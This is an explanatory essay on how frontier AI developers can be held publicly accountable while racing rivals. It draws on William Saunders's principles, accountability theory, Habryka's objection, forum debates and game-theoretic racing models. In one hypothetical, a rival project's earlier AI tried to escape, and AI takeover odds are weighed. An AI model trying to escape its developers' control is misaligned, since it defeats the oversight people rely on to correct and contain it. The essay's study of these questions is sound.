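# Public accountability of AI developers under competitive pressure

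## What the principle asks of an AI developer

A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several frontier developers are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most things a human can. Their managers decide which models to train, how long to test them and when to release them. Some of those decisions could harm people who have never used the product and have no say in the company. One proposed answer is public accountability, which would require a developer to explain its conduct to outsiders who can judge it and impose consequences. Competition makes this difficult because a company that takes time to explain itself may fall behind one that doesn't. A company that depends partly on its reputation also has a motive to explain itself flatteringly.

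The *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) states the central idea in general terms, that an organisation whose technology imposes significant risks on everyone must involve the public and the scientific community in deciding how to avoid or reduce them. Saunders gave this evidence to a US Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024, after publishing an essay on the problem, *Principles for the AGI Race*, on the online forum LessWrong on 30 August. He had worked at OpenAI from 2021 until he resigned on 15 February 2024, first on its Alignment team and then on the Superalignment team that grew out of it, where he studied ways for people to supervise AI systems and understand their inner workings. He later worked at METR, which tests frontier models, and has since left.

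Saunders began working out the principles while OpenAI was discussing its Preparedness Framework, an early example of a safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's version covered cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomous AI systems and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Its top risk level, "Critical", described systems that could endanger all of humanity. One draft left open whether OpenAI could release models at the "High" or "Critical" level. After several employees objected, the company promised not to release such models unless it could reduce the risk. Saunders knew of no law at the time that would have stopped it from releasing one anyway. A public promise that no law enforces is called a voluntary commitment.

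### Two errors and eight principles

Saunders imagines himself as a physicist in the 1940s who joins the Manhattan Project to keep Hitler from having the only atomic bomb, and then watches his work destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He wants rules that would have guided that physicist well even if the physicist was biased, misinformed or deliberately manipulated. Choosing the act with the best predicted consequences would not help, because the physicist's errors would be in the predictions. So Saunders looks for rules that would be good for anyone in a similar situation to adopt, including people who misunderstand it.

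Saunders wants to prevent, among other errors, bad high-risk decisions. He calls a decision high-risk when one can reasonably argue that an option carries some risk of disaster, up to human extinction. Before the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, some scientists worried that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but calculations persuaded them that it would not. Saunders could accept the test on that evidence. He would have opposed it on much weaker evidence, and he thinks even a one in a thousand chance of doom would probably have been too high. He expects AI companies to face such decisions repeatedly, each time unsure whether the newest system has become dangerous.

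The other error is an unnecessary race. People usually call it a race when two companies hurry to finish first, but Saunders's definition depends on how a company justifies itself. Alice, a developer, is racing against Bob when she takes an action that would be bad for everyone else, and justifies it on the ground that it improves her chance of winning and that the world does better if she wins than if Bob does. Saunders gives no formula, but the reasoning amounts to this:

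Δp × (V<sub>A</sub> − V<sub>B</sub>) > h

Here h is the harm the action does to others, Δp is how much it raises Alice's chance of winning, and V<sub>A</sub> and V<sub>B</sub> are the values to the world of a win by Alice and a win by Bob. In an invented example, Alice puts the chance of disaster at 10% if she wins and 20% if Bob wins, and skipping a round of safety tests would raise her chance of winning by five percentage points. Skipping the tests then lowers the overall chance of disaster by half a percentage point (0.05 × 0.10), so it is worth doing only if the missing tests add less risk than that. If Bob is in fact no more reckless than Alice, skipping the tests has no benefit and only adds risk.

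This all depends on how Alice rates herself against Bob, and she is not a neutral judge of that. Saunders thinks some Western developers would be more responsible than others, but he is uncertain how large the difference is and says it could change over time. Under his definition, Alice is racing even if Bob would move at the same pace whatever she did. He argues that, by this test, anyone at a leading Western developer who thinks slower progress would be better for the world, all else equal, works for a company in a race.

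The eight principles, lightly reworded, are these:

1. Seek authority for your decisions that is as broad and legitimate as circumstances allow.
2. Impose no significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit.
3. When racing, have an exit strategy.
4. Keep accurate information about the state of the race at all times.
5. Work out how bad it would be for your opponent to win, and weigh that against the risks of racing.
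6. Make a serious attempt at alternatives to racing.
7. Give no power to people or structures that nobody can hold to account.
8. Notice when you cannot uphold your own principles.

Principles 1 and 2 apply to high-risk decisions, and Principles 3 to 6 apply to races. Three of them require Alice to estimate the terms of her sum properly: Principle 2 covers h, Principle 4 covers Δp, and Principle 5 covers the gap between the two outcomes. But she could follow all three in good faith and still get the answer she wanted, so Principles 1 and 7 bring in other people.

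### Who gets a say, and who gets the power

Saunders's example for Principle 1 is again the Manhattan Project, whose leaders kept Congress mostly uninformed about its existence and purpose. He says he doesn't know the history well enough to say what else they could have done. But he thinks keeping a secret from one's own legislature requires an extremely strong reason, and that serious doubt about whether Congress would approve was a reason to inform it. When the risk falls on the whole world, he would ideally involve people outside the United States too. He would also involve the public and try to measure its opinion, because a government cannot be relied on to represent the public on a matter the public has never debated.

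The phrase "as circumstances allow" matters because Saunders accepts that a decision-maker will stop widening the circle at some point. Consultation takes time, information may leak to an enemy, or no realistic process would be more legitimate than the one already in use. He tries to prevent secrecy from becoming a blanket excuse by saying that anyone who invokes it should have a specific threat in mind, based on current intelligence. He adds that decision-makers can often consult people in advance about hypothetical cases without giving anything away. Advance consultation may be his most practical suggestion for an AI developer. A company could ask outsiders today what it should do with a model that crosses some threshold of danger, without revealing how close its own models are.

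At a minimum, the decision must involve people without a conflict of interest. That rules out a decision made only by people with vast amounts of money or power at stake. Saunders also distrusts those who have spent years building a system and making it safe, because he thinks it is hard to do that work while thinking critically about what could go wrong. On this view, a company's own safety team does not meet the minimum, however sincere its members are. Principle 2 also requires independent parties to review the case for taking a risk. Saunders ranks an argument that no independent party has examined above only "vibes" as evidence about safety.

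A few disinterested reviewers could satisfy this minimum, which falls far short of the ideal of consulting the public of many countries. Saunders gives no rule for how far toward that ideal a particular developer must go. His critics concentrated on the ideal and doubted that a company can be candid with an audience as large as the public. In answer to a reader, Saunders restated the aim more modestly as an attempt to "expand the circle of accountability".

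Principle 7 deals with the moment when power changes hands. Leo Szilárd and Albert Einstein wrote to warn President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb was possible, and they briefly had some influence over whether the United States would pursue the idea. By the end they had no power over how it used the bomb. Szilárd and other scientists then signed a petition asking President Truman to tell Japan the terms of surrender, and let it accept or refuse them, before using atomic weapons. They gave the petition to James F. Byrnes to pass on, but it never reached Truman. General Leslie Groves, the project's director, responded by looking for evidence that Szilárd had broken the law.

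Saunders cannot say whether withholding the letter to Roosevelt would have changed anything, but the story shows that the scientists' bargaining position weakened badly. They had something to withhold at the start and only a petition at the end. The principle therefore applies to the people who supply a developer with power, such as its researchers. Before they hand over their work, they should ask who can hold the company's leaders to account, because they may have no means of insisting on accountability afterwards.

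### The parts of accountability

Applying either principle requires knowing what counts as holding a developer to account, and "accountability" is a notoriously loose term. Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht University, complained in 2007 that it had come to resemble a dustbin full of good intentions. His paper *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability more strictly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, or audience. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the audience can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

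The audience also needs a standard to judge by. Bovens does not emphasize this, though he notes that different audiences apply different criteria of responsible conduct. The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane include standards in their definition. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (2005), they write that accountability means some actors have the right to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether they have met them and to impose sanctions if they have not. Together, the two accounts give accountability six parts: actor, audience, standard, information, judgement and consequence.

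Suppose a developer releases a model under its own safety framework, with no law or outside auditor involved. The developer is the actor, and it also wrote the standard, ran the tests that supply the information, and judged whether the results met the standard. Outsiders can supply only a consequence, by thinking worse of the company and perhaps acting on that as customers, employees or voters. The arrangement therefore depends on the company's reputational incentive, meaning what it expects to gain or lose from what outsiders believe about it. But outsiders form those beliefs largely from what the company has told them. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter signed in 2024 by Saunders and other current and former employees of AI companies, made the same complaint. It said that developers held substantial non-public knowledge of their systems' capabilities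 and of how well their protective measures worked, but had only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society.

On Bovens's account, a voluntary commitment can produce accountability, because an actor may impose the obligation on itself, as in a voluntary audit, and the consequence may be informal. Bad publicity, for example, ruined the public image and career of Édith Cresson, a European commissioner accused of nepotism and corruption. The audience need not impose the consequence itself. Many ombudsmen and audit offices cannot punish anyone, but they report to a parliament that can put pressure on those with the power to punish. Some consequence must be possible, however, because without one, Bovens says, the actor is merely providing information.

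Who is entitled to hold the powerful to account is a separate question. Grant and Keohane contrast two answers: the people who entrusted them with power, or the people whom their actions affect. In their example, World Bank officials feel accountable because they answer to the states that created the bank, while critics call the bank unaccountable because it does not answer to the poor people its policies affect. A developer's directors could likewise say truthfully that they answer to their investors, and a member of the public who bears the risk could reply that this does not help her. Principle 1 sides with those who bear the risk. Accountability is broad when it is owed to the general public or to everyone at risk, and narrow when it is owed to a small, informed body such as an auditor or a board.

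Bovens has doubts about the broad kind of accountability because interest groups and public panels often have no means of judging or sanctioning, and do not always form a clearly bounded body with which the actor could hold a debate. He leaves open the empirical question of whether they amount to full accountability. But one of his own examples suggests that a diffuse audience that rarely acts may still affect conduct, if the people it watches believe that it might act. School inspectors in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom publish their reports on individual schools online. In 2007 there was little evidence that many parents moved their children or complained because of the detailed reports, yet head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. Independent inspectors wrote those reports, however, and a developer that publishes its own test results faces less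 pressure.

### Transparency comes short of it, and consent comes before it

Publishing test results is a form of transparency. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition of accountability because it provides information but does not by itself bring scrutiny from any particular audience. A developer could publish hundreds of pages on a new model and still face nobody with the competence to question them or the power to act on the answers.

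A public that votes on whether a developer may train a certain model gives or refuses consent beforehand, whereas accountability applies after the developer has acted. Grant and Keohane illustrate the difference with the US constitution, under which the president can veto a bill before it becomes law and Congress can impeach an official for past conduct. Strictly speaking, much of Principle 1 concerns consent and consultation, and Principle 7 concerns accountability. In practice the two overlap, because a body that can punish a bad release can usually make its views known before the next one. Bovens also counts the power to block a decision among the consequences an accountable actor may face.

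Accountability can help with the worst risks only in advance, by making a developer behave more carefully because it expects to be judged on its smaller failures and broken promises. After a disaster, there might be nobody left to hold the developer to account, and a fine would be an inadequate response to millions of deaths. Bovens accepts that accountability can work through anticipation, as do Grant and Keohane. Whether it does so for companies under competitive pressure is an empirical question.

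Three questions help to assess whether public accountability works for an AI developer. They build on a test for public agencies in *Does Public Accountability Work?* (Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart, 2008), which examines the information an audience receives, the debate it can have with the actor and the consequences that may follow. First, does the audience learn enough to judge the developer, which holds most of the evidence? Second, can the audience, or someone acting on its findings, impose consequences serious enough to matter beside the rewards of getting ahead of a rival? Third, does the prospect of judgement improve the developer's conduct, or only its appearance? The third question is the hardest to answer from outside. The paper describes an "accountability trap" that other scholars had reported in government, in which officials who were measured more often and more intensely became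 better at meeting the requirements, but not necessarily at the work the requirements were supposed to measure.

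## Arguments over who should hold developers to account

The simplest argument for making developers answer to a broad audience is that people who bear a risk should have a say in whether anyone takes it. Saunders made this argument in 2024 over SB 1047, a proposed California law on frontier models. Anthropic's state and local policy lead had written a letter defending an approach that relied on liability after a disaster, with no oversight beforehand. According to the letter, this should appeal to sceptics about catastrophic risk, who could ignore dangers they did not believe in "at their own peril". Saunders replied that the company would not be the only one in peril. He expected the first AI catastrophe to come from a developer that had miscalculated the risk or did not believe in it, and the prospect of a lawsuit does little to restrain such a developer.

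Insiders also have their own interests. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive made the main decision on whether a model was safe enough to release, and he could override the Safety Advisory Group. Saunders found nothing definite in the framework about a role for outsiders. He also saw that the company could fire a dissenting member of the group and then press them to sign an agreement not to discuss the matter with the public or the government. OpenAI already had exit agreements under which departing employees could lose vested equity, worth millions of dollars, if they criticised the company. It began to withdraw these agreements only after they became public and people inside and outside the company objected. This modestly supports a broad audience, because exposure changed what the company did, although its own employees' complaints may have mattered as much as the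 public's.

A small circle can also miss its own mistakes. In his essay, Saunders had used the calculations before the Trinity test as his example of overwhelming evidence. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum corrected him, writing that Enrico Fermi and others kept rechecking the calculations until the day of the test. The physicists' report, published afterwards, concluded that further work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that a future AGI project will have equally serious arguments, with fewer calculations and more speculation, and that the White House will let in few outside experts for fear of leaks.

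*Total research transparency would be nice*, an insider's account of work at METR, describes months when only a tiny group there could see and discuss everything that AI companies had supplied for its Frontier Risk Report. The companies could redact the material as they saw fit before anyone else read it. When the group could talk to a wider range of peers, new considerations and ways of framing the problem came up. This is one participant's recollection. Because the peers were presumably specialists too, it is better evidence for consulting more experts than for consulting the public.

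Only the argument from risk requires that the public hold developers to account. A few dozen outside experts would probably catch more technical errors than a million ordinary readers, and any competent person with nothing at stake can offset an insider's conflict of interest. Someone could therefore accept most of the case for broad scrutiny and still think the public is the wrong group to provide it.

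### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka (2019), who worked on LessWrong, took roughly that position five years before Saunders in *Integrity and accountability are core parts of rationality*. He argues that people form accurate beliefs largely where accuracy earns them money and social standing, and that positions of power tend to reward something else. A competent person in power may therefore see the world less accurately than a competent person without it. Habryka concludes that powerful people need someone to check that they do what they say they will do, and that they should choose that person carefully.

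Habryka's central claim is that the larger the audience, the simpler the principles one can act on. A very large audience will apply the lowest common denominator of its members' values, which will rarely match what a person who has thought hard about morality believes is right. If a developer promises never to release a model that can design a new pathogen, millions of people could understand that promise and notice a news report that the company had broken it. The developer could instead promise to release a model only if the remaining risk is smaller than the risk of leaving the market to a less careful rival. That might sometimes be the better policy, but hardly anyone outside the company could tell whether it had kept to it.

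He then describes what happens to an organisation that tries to answer to "the public" anyway. Somebody misunderstands one of its public statements, so it communicates less. With less information, people misunderstand it more, and it communicates less again. Eventually outsiders cannot see its actions or intentions, and everything it says passes through a PR department that has little interest in whether people end up with true beliefs. This can happen even if the organisation has good intentions throughout.

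Habryka mentions another drawback, which applies to audiences of any size. If people punish someone for every departure from a stated principle, that person will stick to it even after the evidence turns against it. Safety frameworks have this problem because a developer that weakens its framework after learning that a test was useless can look much like one that does so because a rival is catching up. To punish only the second developer, an audience must be able to examine the reasons for the change.

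His remedy is to choose a much smaller group that one trusts to evaluate one's actions very closely, and to let a broader audience see how they do it. He cites auditors and nonprofit boards as common examples. He also warns against making the group too small or filling it with people who think alike, because too few people will then be watching for gaps between actions and stated beliefs. A small circle of trust also limits the resources that people can coordinate under shared principles. The right audience lies between these errors, but he gives no method for finding it.

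Habryka and Saunders disagree about the number of people and, more fundamentally, about how complex the rules should be. Habryka sees room for complex principles as a benefit. Saunders wants rules that still work when the person applying them is biased or deceived, and a complicated rule gives such a person more opportunities to reach the convenient answer. For a developer under competitive pressure, a crude promise that a newspaper can check may be safer than a subtle one that only the company can interpret.

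### The argument in the comments

The day after Saunders posted his essay, the LessWrong user Raemon replied, quoting Habryka's passage on audiences in full. Raemon wanted Principle 1 to be true, but suspected that its truth depended heavily on the phrase about circumstances, and thought that broad sources of authority were often more confused than narrow ones. Another commenter said more bluntly that pressure to meet the public's standards makes organisations do PR instead of telling the truth.

 

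Raemon also wondered whether anyone able to raise the capital for a frontier lab would aspire to such principles. If not, the size of the audience hardly matters, because the people who most need judging will not volunteer to be judged.

Saunders conceded that this part of the essay was under-defined and that he might have been too idealistic, and he was less optimistic than when he wrote it. He kept only the aim of widening the circle of accountability, even if a developer did so cautiously for fear of things breaking down. This aim is easier to defend than the original principle, but it is also much easier to satisfy, since a company could meet it by adding one outside adviser.

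A further comment proposed informing people instead of seeking their authority. The public would learn how capable the models are, how whistleblowing works, how the company decides whether a model is safe, how that process runs in practice and what it concluded. Other relevant groups would ideally get more detail. The commenter expected "natural mechanisms" to prevent huge problems once people knew this, but did not name the mechanisms. *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, an article in a law journal, makes the ability to sanction the powerful a condition of accountability, much as Bovens requires a possible consequence. The proposal provides information but does not ensure that anyone can impose a sanction. Informed employees might resign and informed legislators might act, but a bystander in a country with no frontier developer could do very little.

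In her Reith Lectures for the BBC, excerpted as *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that deception damages trust more than secrecy does. Publishing everything removes secrecy, but it can leave deception in place and bury readers in material they cannot assess. People who expect strangers to read every word may also write evasively. This supports Habryka's suspicion of public statements, but for a different reason. He sees misunderstanding as driving an organisation towards silence, while in O'Neill's account the expectation of publicity can make people less candid from the start, even if nobody misreads them. She preferred informed and independent judgement of an institution's work, which is close to Habryka's remedy. But he asks the organisation to pick people it trusts, and she is concerned with whether everyone else has good reason to trust what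 those people report.

### A cautious project and a reckless rival

The most detailed exchange concerned Principle 2. Saunders had suggested that benefits 1.1 times the costs would not justify imposing a serious risk on others, but that benefits ten times the costs perhaps could. A commenter objected that requiring a tenfold margin would cripple many responsible developers. In the commenter's example, a US government project estimates that its current plans carry an 8% chance of AI takeover, meaning that AI systems seize control from people. It estimates a 50% chance for a Chinese project that takes almost no precautions. An earlier version of the Chinese project's AI recently tried to escape.

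Suppose that the Chinese project will go ahead and win if the American one stops. Going ahead then cuts the risk to the world from 50% to 8%, a benefit of 42 percentage points. The commenter judges an action in isolation when counting its harm, so the full 8 points count against the American project even though the world is safer with it. The ratio is

(50 − 8) ÷ 8 = 5.25

This ratio falls well short of ten, so the rule stops the cautious project and leaves the world with the 50% risk. To pass, the project would have to reduce its own risk to about 4.5%, since at 5% the ratio would still be only nine.

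The same commenter thought the rule would cover developers' ordinary work. AI companies did not appear to protect their algorithmic secrets robustly, so a dangerous actor could steal their research and do great harm with it. A fairly responsible company probably could not achieve a tenfold margin without spending a crippling amount on security. The commenter argued that responsible actors who followed the policy "likely wouldn't exist", but conceded that the policy might be both crippling and good.

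The example shows that strict principles can do harm when only some competitors follow them. Saunders chose his principles as rules for anyone in a similar position, and the Chinese project would fail the tenfold test by a much wider margin. If both projects obeyed the test, neither would proceed and the world would face neither risk. Yet an exception for the more careful competitor invites abuse, because every developer can regard itself as the 8% project.

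The commenter also stipulates that the risk estimates are reasonable, for instance because third parties with no conflict of interest have had access to both projects, but getting such estimates is the hardest part of the problem. A real developer would more likely have its own estimate of its own risk and a guess about its rival's. If the true figures were 20% for the developer and 15% for the rival, racing ahead would make the world more dangerous. The example also leaves out any agreement under which both sides slow down. *Against racing to AGI*, a draft paper by Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues that the case for racing underestimates the risks, overestimates the private benefits and neglects such alternatives. The paper disputes a different claim from the commenter's, that racing serves the self-interest of major powers, but neglecting alternatives would weaken either claim.

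Another participant suggested dropping the number and asking instead how many people without a conflict of interest had thought carefully about the decision, how diverse they were, and whether they broadly agreed that it was better for humanity. The participant imagined a US project that had published an account of its situation and its safety case, meaning its argument that the system would not behave dangerously. Machine learning researchers around the world had examined the case, and nearly all thought the danger unlikely if the project took certain precautions. The participant would be fairly happy for that project to proceed, but would still want an attempt at a deal with China. In a second scenario, the only alignment experts who had studied the question deeply were company employees and about ten advisers picked by the government. If the project went ahead in that case, the participant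 would wonder whether it had become the villain.

This test is probably the most useful idea in the thread, because it sets a standard between satisfying one friendly auditor and satisfying all of humanity. It requires the project to publish, but gives most weight to the judgement of people who can follow the technical argument. It has no rule for cases where the profession is divided or its consensus turns out to be wrong. A reply broadly accepted the idea, but warned that any such norm has to cope with public discourse that is "sometimes very insane".

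Saunders then withdrew the tenfold margin as a measure of percentage points of existential risk. He said he had been conflating different kinds of decisions, and that a margin might be something of a crutch. He perhaps wanted a 95% chance that the action does more good than harm, after allowing for one's own bias. The revised test depends on how sure the developer is about the direction of the effect, whatever its size. A project with an 8% risk could pass if its rival's risk were 50%, because its estimates would have to be badly wrong to reverse the comparison, but it almost certainly could not pass if its rival's were 9%. He remained suspicious of anyone who finds the case exactly balanced and ships the product.

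But a biased developer can be 95% sure of almost anything, so the revision makes independent review more important than under the old rule. In a later comment, Saunders made more allowance for circumstances. He said he would not fault someone who had thought the matter through and concluded that something was wrong but that there was no real way to change it, as long as they kept looking for ways to push in the right direction.

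### Testing the spiral

Habryka's spiral is a chain of empirical claims, and he gives no example or measurement to support any of them. He labels the post as early-stage thinking, though he is highly confident that it points at something real. The first claim, that someone will always misread a public statement, is hard to doubt. It is less certain that an organisation will respond by saying less, since it could explain itself at greater length instead, depending on how much silence would harm it. It is unclear that saying less always produces more misunderstanding, because a company that publishes less gives people less to misread. Companies also have other reasons for guarded language, such as lawsuits and trade secrets, so a PR department's control over every statement does not prove that answering to the public caused that control.

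The spiral also depends on the organisation being free to stop talking. If a law requires a developer to disclose its test results, or an inspector publishes them, the developer cannot simply go silent when it is misunderstood, although it may still use evasive wording. The objection is therefore strongest against voluntary public accountability, in which the developer decides what to say.

A nonprofit board, one of his two examples of a small audience, has already been tried at OpenAI. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back in the post within days. Saunders concluded that the governance structure had failed, and he lost trust in the former board's ability to govern. The failure shows that close access and formal power may not be enough when the people being judged have powerful supporters, though one case does not discredit small audiences.

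### Who appoints the judges?

Even if the small group works as Habryka hopes, it may have no right to decide what risks other people should bear. Grant and Keohane give two grounds for holding the powerful to account: being affected by their actions and having entrusted them with power. An auditor hired by a developer did not entrust it with power and bears no more of the risk than anyone else. The auditor brings knowledge and, with luck, independence, but any authority to judge on the public's behalf has to come from somewhere else.

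Grant and Keohane combine those two grounds with a further distinction, between power-holders who carry out instructions and those who use their own discretion. They call the model direct democracy when affected people give instructions in advance, and populist when those people leave the decision to the power-holder and judge the outcome. Nobody can instruct a developer in advance on every test and release, so the public would mostly have to judge outcomes. Since judgement after a disaster comes too late, the public would have to judge smaller, recurring matters, such as whether the company published the evaluations it promised, and a trusted group could report on those.

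A publicly appointed body could give a small audience a claim to speak for others that a hired auditor lacks, but politics may shape its judgement. An early version of SB 1047 would have created a Frontier Model Division to advise California's attorney general, with no power to impose fines. Saunders thought it could have recruited people who understood the technology and represented the public's interests in high-risk decisions. Anthropic successfully argued for its removal, saying that its mandate was too vague and that its opinions or political agenda might harm start-ups and independent developers as well as frontier companies. Saunders admitted that the division might have worked badly, but thought Anthropic should have tried to improve or replace it.

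Such a body would also have answered to only one American state, while the risks could affect everyone. Grant and Keohane ask what accountability can mean without global democracy, and look for practical improvements among seven types of mechanism, including legal, market, peer and reputational pressure. Under this approach, no single audience would need every qualification to hold AI developers to account. Experts could examine the evidence, courts could impose penalties, and the public could watch both and stop trusting either if it performed badly.

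Some proposals already divide the work in this way. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* recommends that the public know what the latest systems can do and be able to observe and criticise the people making the hard decisions. Scientists would study the latest models and criticise the safety case, while the model weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, would be kept from terrorists. The essay also points out that the Manhattan Project kept its secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union, so secrecy can exclude people with a legitimate claim to know without stopping an enemy from finding out.

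The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, written around a proposed US–China deal on safe development, divides access further. It separates the questions of who may see algorithmic secrets, who may have real-time access to data centres, who may know about experiments and training runs in progress, and after how long a delay. Such a scheme can give specialists the detail they need without publishing it to everyone, but it also gives great power to whoever sets the levels of access. The companies controlled the redactions at METR, so for months they decided how many people could look for mistakes.

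## Models of racing and reputation

Saunders and Habryka disagree largely about the incentives that shape how a developer reacts when a rival gains on it and what it says when many people are judging it. Game theorists and economists have built simple mathematical models of both situations. These models can show whether a danger arises even when everyone involved is sensible, and whether a plausible remedy would make matters worse, but they can't show that real companies behave this way.

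### Why safety falls when a race is close

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

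Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team does not mind who wins when e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose that two teams, Alice and Bob, know each other's capabilities, and that Alice leads by an amount Δ. If she chooses safety level s, Bob can beat her only by cutting his own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to him, because that is his chance of ending up with an AI that works. Letting Alice win is worth s(1 − e), the chance that her AI works multiplied by the value he puts on her success. Bob therefore holds back as long as

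s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

Alice wants to be as safe as she can without tempting Bob to undercut her. She therefore chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is her lead and e is the enmity, or total safety if her lead is larger than e. At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.6 leaves a 40% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90% chance. At an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.6 allows total safety. Alice wins in every case, and the risk of disaster comes from the safety she gives up to deter Bob.

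Alice and Bob both know the risk, and neither thinks any outcome is worse than a disaster. Telling them more about the danger would therefore change nothing, but holding one of them to a standard might. Armstrong and colleagues did not include a regulator in their model, but its effect is easy to work out from their assumptions. If enmity is 1, Alice leads by 0.1, and a regulator forces only her to maintain total safety, Bob can win at any safety level below 0.9. Since he fears a disaster too, he cuts safety no further than he has to, and the chance of disaster falls from 90% to about 10%.

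This result is more hopeful than the argument over the cautious American project and the reckless Chinese one would suggest, but it holds only if Bob fears a disaster as much as Alice does and can confirm that she has to comply. Otherwise, he will cut further to be sure of winning. Alice also loses the race, so she is unlikely to volunteer.

### What the teams know about each other

The most surprising result in the paper concerns information. Armstrong and colleagues compared three cases: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows everything. They gave a formula for the chance of disaster in each case. With two teams, the formulas produce these figures for two sample settings:

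| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The case of a team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, shows why ignorance is safest. With n teams, it has a 1 in n chance of winning. If it cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1 in n cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of s = µ/(en). This gives total safety for the two teams in the table's upper row, but raising the number of teams to five lowers the safety level to 0.4, with a 60% chance of disaster.

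A team that doesn't know any team's capabilities, including its own, has to choose one safety level for both close and easy races. When everyone knows all the capabilities, the leader cuts precautions whenever the runner-up is near. When teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take the risks, so a reckless team wins only if every team is weak. That is usually less likely than a close race, so private information is usually safer than full information. The reverse is true when µ and enmity are both low, as in the lower row.

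In Principle 4, Saunders appears to recommend the opposite, that a racer keep accurate information about the race at all times. He warns people not to "race your own shadow", meaning to speed up because a race seems close without checking whether it is. A competitor just behind may have caught up by copying and be unable to overtake. Einstein later said he would have done nothing had he known the Germans would not succeed in building a bomb. For a race with China, Saunders wants people who track the actual construction of Chinese data centres, and he rejects rough estimates of how fast China could build them.

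The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The ignorant teams in the model know the range of possible capabilities and the odds, so they have no false beliefs, whereas Saunders's racer wrongly believes that a rival is close. If Alice's real lead is 0.6 and she acts as though it were 0.1, she runs a 90% risk of disaster when a 40% risk would have been enough to win. Accurate intelligence helps her, but it does harm when it reveals that a race is close after everyone thought the leader was comfortably ahead.

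The model also leaves out Saunders's main use for the intelligence, which is knowing when to stop. Under his Principle 3, a racer should write down in advance the conditions for leaving the race, such as a lead so large that further speed is unnecessary. The teams in Armstrong's model can't stop or negotiate. The paper concedes in a footnote that secrecy can damage the trust teams would need to reach an agreement.

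The leading Western companies can no longer be totally ignorant of one another's capabilities. Saunders points out that anyone can compare their released models on public benchmarks and see that the race is relatively close. Developers can still choose which further facts to reveal. The racing model gives them a reason to be careful about publishing capabilities, but no reason to hide whether they ran the safety tests they promised. These two kinds of information are hard to separate completely, because the result of a test for dangerous capabilities also reveals how capable the AI system is. A confidential review or a delay before publication could reduce that problem.

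### Five conditions for cooperation

Alice and Bob would both prefer a race in which neither cut precautions. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, described such a situation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each expects to gain by refusing. In their terms, a company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety, security and the social effects of its systems, and defects if it does not. Companies that cooperate can still compete on research and products.

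Let Alice earn a if both companies cooperate, b if she cooperates alone, c if she defects alone and d if both defect. If she thinks that Bob will cooperate with probability t, she should cooperate when

t × a + (1 − t) × b > t × c + (1 − t) × d.

With the invented values a = 10, b = 0, c = 9 and d = 4, Alice cooperates only if she is more than 80% sure of Bob. Askell and colleagues identified five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to one term:

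- **High trust:** Alice becomes more confident that Bob will cooperate, so t rises.
- **Shared upside:** mutual cooperation is worth more. Raising a to 12 lowers the confidence she needs to 57%.
- **Low exposure:** cooperating alone costs less. Raising b to 2 lowers it to 67%.
- **Low advantage:** defecting alone gains less. Reducing c to 7 lowers it to 57%.
- **Shared downside:** mutual defection is worse. Reducing d to 1 lowers it to 50%.

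A close race makes low advantage harder to achieve, because a small saving on safety may be enough to put Alice in front. Askell and colleagues agree with the earlier model on this point but differ on information, because they consider a different kind, namely what a company reveals about its intentions and actions. Revealing this can raise the other company's trust, and when one side demonstrates trust, the other tends to return it. A developer could therefore make the race safer by being open about its conduct but guarded about its capabilities.

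Outside accountability can change payoffs as well as trust. Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and customers make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. They expected these pressures to be weaker for AI because customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

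They also compared two schemes in which American industries regulate themselves. Observers generally rate the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice, above the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. A possible reason is that the nuclear scheme is not purely voluntary, because the institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose meaningful sanctions.

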